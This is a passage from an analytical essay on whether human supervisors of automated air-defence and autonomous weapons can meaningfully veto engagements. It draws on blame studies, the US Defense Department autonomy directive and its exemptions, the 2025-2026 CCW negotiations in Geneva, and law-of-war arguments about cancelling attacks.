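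The researchers then asked five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the person was mostly blameless. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. The researchers acknowledge that five opinions are only anecdotal evidence.

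Larger studies of cars suggest the same. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people read about a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over and then crashed. Readers recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but didn't blame that driver any less. They held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer, even when the driver's mind had wandered.

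Beckers and colleagues cite other studies in which people shifted the blame to the vehicle or its maker when the driver had no way to override it. People may therefore blame a supervisor who has a veto, whether or not anyone could have used it in time. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly reports that people judged the supervisor of a supervised machine more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

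Having no control doesn't always protect people from blame. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, in which people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for an accident than passengers in an ordinary taxi, though neither could steer. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, offers some contrary evidence. Across three studies with 628 people, blame followed whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. The stories in these studies, some of them military, involved people and machines that both acted autonomously, so they match a supervisor with a veto less closely.

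The nearest military example is the reprimand that the army's board recommended, in vain, for the officer in the F/A-18 shootdown.

### Operators of air defences

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defence routinely sets its operators up to fail, without anyone intending it. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied the failures of four in detail. These failures were Patriot's fratricides and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. As designers gave more tasks to machines, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

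The case studies are good evidence of how supervision goes wrong, but they can't show how often it does, because they were chosen from systems that had failed. The shootdowns of the Tornado and Iran Air Flight 655 are also weak evidence about vetoes, because people ordered those shots.

Bode and Watts also say that, for meaningful control, an operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, be able to question the machine instead of over-trusting it, and be able to abort an attack. They consider control at the moment of use decisive, unlike defenders who give much of the credit to limits set beforehand. Drills could test these conditions by teaching some crews about the software's known errors, giving others a view from a second radar, and measuring how much each change raised the stop probability.

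### Whether a named supervisor makes commanders careful

Defenders can reply that a supervisor's influence begins before any track appears. A commander who must put a named officer at the console, and may have to answer for that officer to an inquiry, might think harder before switching on automatic mode. In that case, even a supervisor who never vetoes a shot could reduce wrongful shots.

The available evidence is indirect, because it concerns people who share a task with a machine and not the superiors who assign it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about mistakes in processing bank loans. People rated the human member of a team 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that human. This suggests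 that people don't automatically use a machine to avoid responsibility, but the studies measured opinions about imagined mistakes and not how carefully anyone worked.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The students who worked with the good machine felt less responsible, so the sense of responsibility may fade as weapons improve. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes how people who share a task can unconsciously pass responsibility to co-workers, including automated ones, and suggests this as one possible cause of automation bias. A commander might likewise pass responsibility to a supervisor, and switch on automatic mode more readily because somebody is there to catch its mistakes.

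Fear of blame could also make the supervisor worse at the job. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it. A supervisor who expected the same reaction would have a reason not to veto.

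The philosopher Kate Devitt, in her chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests putting responsibility on people who have time to exercise it. She notes that moral responsibility requires the freedom, knowledge and ability to decide, and consequences that the person could reasonably foresee. A supervisor with two seconds hardly meets those conditions. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients decide beforehand what treatment they want. Commanders would study the system in simulations, slowed down where it acts too fast for people to follow, and then authorise its future actions. The proposal is untested, though Aegis captains already do something similar when they approve doctrine statements. Captain Galluch's reluctance to activate those statements fits the defenders' reply, but his long experience would explain it equally well.

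A drill could test the reply directly by having commanders decide when and where to allow automatic fire, some with a named officer at the console and some with nobody there. If commanders with a supervisor allowed it for shorter periods or over smaller areas, the supervisor would have prevented some wrongful shots without touching a control. If they allowed it more freely, the supervisor would have to veto enough wrongful shots to make up for the extra risk.

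## What the on-the-loop label changes in military rules and treaty talks

Officials have had to write rules for supervised weapons without the results such drills could provide. In the United States, whether the Pentagon's most senior officials must review a new weapon can depend on whether it is labeled "operator-supervised". The label has so far had almost no effect in the international talks on autonomous weapons.

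### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". No provision requires a person to approve each shot, or even to watch the weapon while it operates. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, a commander's decision to activate a weapon at a particular place and time may well count as the required judgment. A weapon therefore doesn't breach the directive just because its supervisor's veto is useless.

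The directive does require three officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to objects that are not targets and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. For this approval, the officials verify that demonstrations have shown the displays, training and procedures to be good enough for people to exercise the required judgment.

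A weapon with both automatic and semi-automatic modes needs the review too, even if its crews rarely use the automatic one. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover mines.

### The exemption for supervised defences

Two groups of supervised weapons skip the senior review. The directive's conditions for them differ more than they seem to at first.

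| Condition | Defence of bases and crewed platforms | Defence of uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Operator-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | "materiel targets" | "materiel targets" |
| Purpose | "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | "for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" |
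| People protected | "installations with personnel" or "platforms with onboard personnel" | None required |

The directive requires the defence of bases to be "static", but it allows a networked defence in which the weapon is "not co-located with the installation". For ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, the defence can be "onboard and/or networked".

Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. The armed services must still test them, train their operators and have lawyers examine them. Before development and again before fielding, officials must also document why the exemption applies. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the conditions of its exemption, so a captain couldn't decide alone to attack distant aircraft with a system exempted for local defence.

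### Whether the exemption survives an empty veto

Officials could still call a ship's gun operator-supervised if its override window were so short that no supervisor ever vetoed a shot, as long as the supervisor could halt it after the first few wrong shots. A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. A critic could argue that the gun fails this test, but stopping a run of engagements fits the definition as well as vetoing the first one does.

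The definition covers only a weapon's design, so a service can claim the exemption without showing that a real crew has ever stopped an engagement. Senior reviewers would ask for something close to that evidence before fielding. The exemption therefore lets a supervised weapon skip the review most likely to reveal that its supervisor is ineffective. The services' own checks cover many of the same issues, but they leave the organisation that wants the weapon to judge it.

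Even if the supervisor contributed nothing, the other conditions would still restrict the weapon a good deal. For bases and crewed platforms, they limit automatic fire to local defence against objects, during attacks too fast or too dense for people to approve each shot, when lives depend on the defence. People accept automatic mode for these reasons, which apply just as well to active protection systems on armoured vehicles, whose crews can't veto individual engagements.

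The condition about targets gives limited protection. A fighter or an airliner is presumably materiel, just as a missile is, so the condition excludes weapons that target soldiers on foot but does not protect a pilot. The condition also depends on intended use. In 2003, Patriot crews were defending against missiles, the kind of use the exemption is meant for, when their interceptors hit two friendly jets.

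Another problem with justifying the exemption by the urgency of an attack is that, although an officer can't approve every interception, three officials in Washington could examine the design years earlier. Familiarity is a more likely explanation. Patriot and Aegis had been in service for nearly 30 years when the department issued the first version of the directive in 2012, and reviewing every such weapon from scratch would have meant a lot of paperwork about well-known systems. That reason is much weaker for a new defence that relies on machine learning to classify tracks, but the exemption covers such a system on the same terms.

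The exemption for uncrewed vehicles depends far more on the supervisor. It doesn't require the defence to be local, the attack to be time-critical, or anyone's life to be in danger. The supervisor may also be far away, on a link that an enemy can jam. If the supervisor can't veto a shot or halt the weapon, the only conditions left are that the weapon attacks materiel and does so defensively. Anyone who accepts the collapse claim for some weapons has good reason to narrow this part of the exemption first.

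The department could test the supervisor's value without abolishing the exemption. It already requires a document explaining why a weapon qualifies, and it could require that document to include the results of a drill like the one in the previous section. A service whose supervisors stopped nothing in the drill and couldn't halt the system would then have to go through the senior review.

This wording may change. An article by 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed a Washington Post report that President Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days. By late September, the government had published no new version. The same report described American diplomats' actions at the international talks that month, which give some idea of the direction the administration favours.

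### The draft text in Geneva

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements for a possible new instrument.

That draft has no separate category for supervised weapons. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system by its ability to find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. A weapon in automatic mode does this whenever its supervisor does not intervene. The draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later, which could allow an exemption for defensive weapons.

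In September 2026 the group's chair explained to delegates how to read a revised version. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said the wording was based on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, an Aegis ship would seem to be covered because it has Auto-Special, even if its captain never activates the setting. He also distinguished a group of targets that people had selected, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon selects targets. An Aegis doctrine statement about low, fast tracks with no friendly reply describes a category. The American directive makes the same distinction, treating "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a selected target but not a general class of aircraft.

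The clause closest to the supervisor's role covers deactivation. Under the December draft, states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms by which they destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can reach after launch would meet the standard if it destroyed itself after a set time, so the clause allows weapons with people out of the loop. For a supervised weapon, the clause calls for the ability to halt it but not a veto over each shot, and it doesn't define "timely".

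Other parts of the draft affect supervision less directly. It recommends, but does not require, that states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. A cap on engagements would partly substitute for a supervisor. If the 24-missile system in the earlier example could fire only five missiles before asking for permission, it would stop after five wrongful launches even if its supervisor had noticed nothing. The draft also recommends measures against automation bias, so the drafters evidently recognised that a person at a console may not be much of a safeguard.

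### What governments and organisations want from supervision

Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 classed some supervised weapons with unsupervised ones, now wants to preserve the draft's measures. Its 1 September statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), lists the "ability to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon among the elements of human control to keep, along with a responsible chain of command, restrictions on how the weapon operates, and assurances that only a human can change its targets and mission. None of these is a veto over a single engagement. The organisation didn't ask for one as a condition of starting negotiations, although it did want a ban on weapons that target people.

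The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts even more weight on limits set beforehand. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the draft's measures for human judgement and control, and calls for two additions. One would ban weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The other would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because other objects can change status. A civilian bus may carry troops for a day and then go back to carrying passengers before the strike.

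A defence that fires only at missiles would comply with both additions, whether or not anybody was watching it. Under the ICRC's proposals, the acceptability of existing air defences therefore depends mainly on what they attack, which favours most of them. But restricting the targets does not help when the sensors are wrong. If the computer mistook an airliner for a missile, somebody would still have to stop the weapon.

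Türkiye asked for the weakest reading of the draft. In the same transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". Türkiye also wanted to ensure that the text allowed a weapon to act by itself within limits a person had authorised, including for self-protection. This is close to the defenders' position on automatic modes, and it would let each state decide whether to require supervision.

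The British position is less clear. On 22 October, 50 states, among them Ireland, France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the UK didn't join them. That shows reluctance about the mandate, but not how much the British government values a veto.

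The United States and Russia did more than decline to sign. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Washington Post's finding that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. 谭 reported for Xinhua that the deletions also covered language on predictable and reliable operation and on ethical considerations. The review requirement would have mattered more to automatic modes than the clause on deactivation. A supervisor who sees a target only when the weapon is preparing to fire can hardly review it, so states would have had to argue that approving a type of target in advance was enough.

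The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The November conference

The main question at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, was whether to begin those negotiations. The Irish-led group wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate.

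The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text at about two in the morning still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The final wording doesn't settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

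Accounts of the outcome differ in tone. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting as a significant step forward. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that supports a treaty, calls the outcome a failure and thinks states serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. ABC News added in the headline of *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that there was no firm commitment. The facts they report are compatible, since states will draft something but any one of them can stop it from becoming law.

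The decision doesn't mention supervision. The conference didn't change the international obligations of states that use automatic modes, and the argument about late vetoes still depends on the existing law of war.

### Whether a late veto makes an attack unlawful

The legal defence of automatic modes begins with who has legal duties. The December draft restates the accepted position that the law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines", meaning no weapon can itself obey or break the law. The people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. An officer who switches on automatic mode is deciding on the interceptions that follow. If that officer has good grounds to expect that only missiles will match the conditions, and has limited the time and area accordingly,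 the officer has met these duties before the first launch.

On this view, it makes no legal difference that nobody could have stopped a particular shot. Artillery shells can't be recalled either, and that doesn't make them unlawful. The draft similarly prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. That rule depends on what the commander can foresee, not on the length of the override window.

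The United States and Russia take this argument further and hold that existing law is sufficient. Other states see gaps in accountability, according to the group's chair in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026, because the law places obligations on states and individuals while a machine selects the targets. An officer who approved a type of target may not have known that a particular airliner would match it, and a supervisor with two seconds may have had no chance to find out.

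Those who think lawful use requires timely intervention can also cite an older treaty, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so interceptions are not exempt. These critics argue that if a weapon fires too quickly for anyone to notice in time that a target is not military, its users have ensured that the duty to cancel or suspend will never apply to them.

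Defenders reply that the duty begins only when somebody learns that the target is wrong, and that the law requires only feasible precautions. Checking each track may not be feasible when eight missiles arrive together. Moreover, the United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol.

The strength of each side's argument depends on how long the weapon runs after a person last judged the situation. The comparison with a shell fits an Auto-Special statement that a captain switches on when missiles appear and switches off 20 minutes later, because the captain's knowledge of the surrounding sea is still current. It fits poorly when a drone searches a region for eight hours. In that time the bus in the ICRC's example may have changed back, and only somebody able to intervene could take account of it. So the legal case for requiring a means of intervention is strongest when there is time to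 intervene, and weakest against the sea-skimming missiles for which armed forces want automatic modes.

The law of targeting also offers little protection against the best-known failures, in which forces shot down their own pilots, because it mainly protects civilians and others who are not fighting. Military policy covers these pilots better. The American directive defines an "unintended engagement" as any use of force against people or things that the commanders or operators did not mean to attack, which includes friendly aircraft.

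Even if the defenders are right, a commander who knows that the supervisor can't object in time can't legally count that supervisor as a precaution to protect civilians. The choice of place, hours and target conditions would have to make the attack lawful on its own, as it would for a weapon that nobody was watching. A commander who relied on the supervisor to stop a mistaken attack on an airliner, knowing there were only two seconds to object, would struggle to defend that plan to an inquiry.
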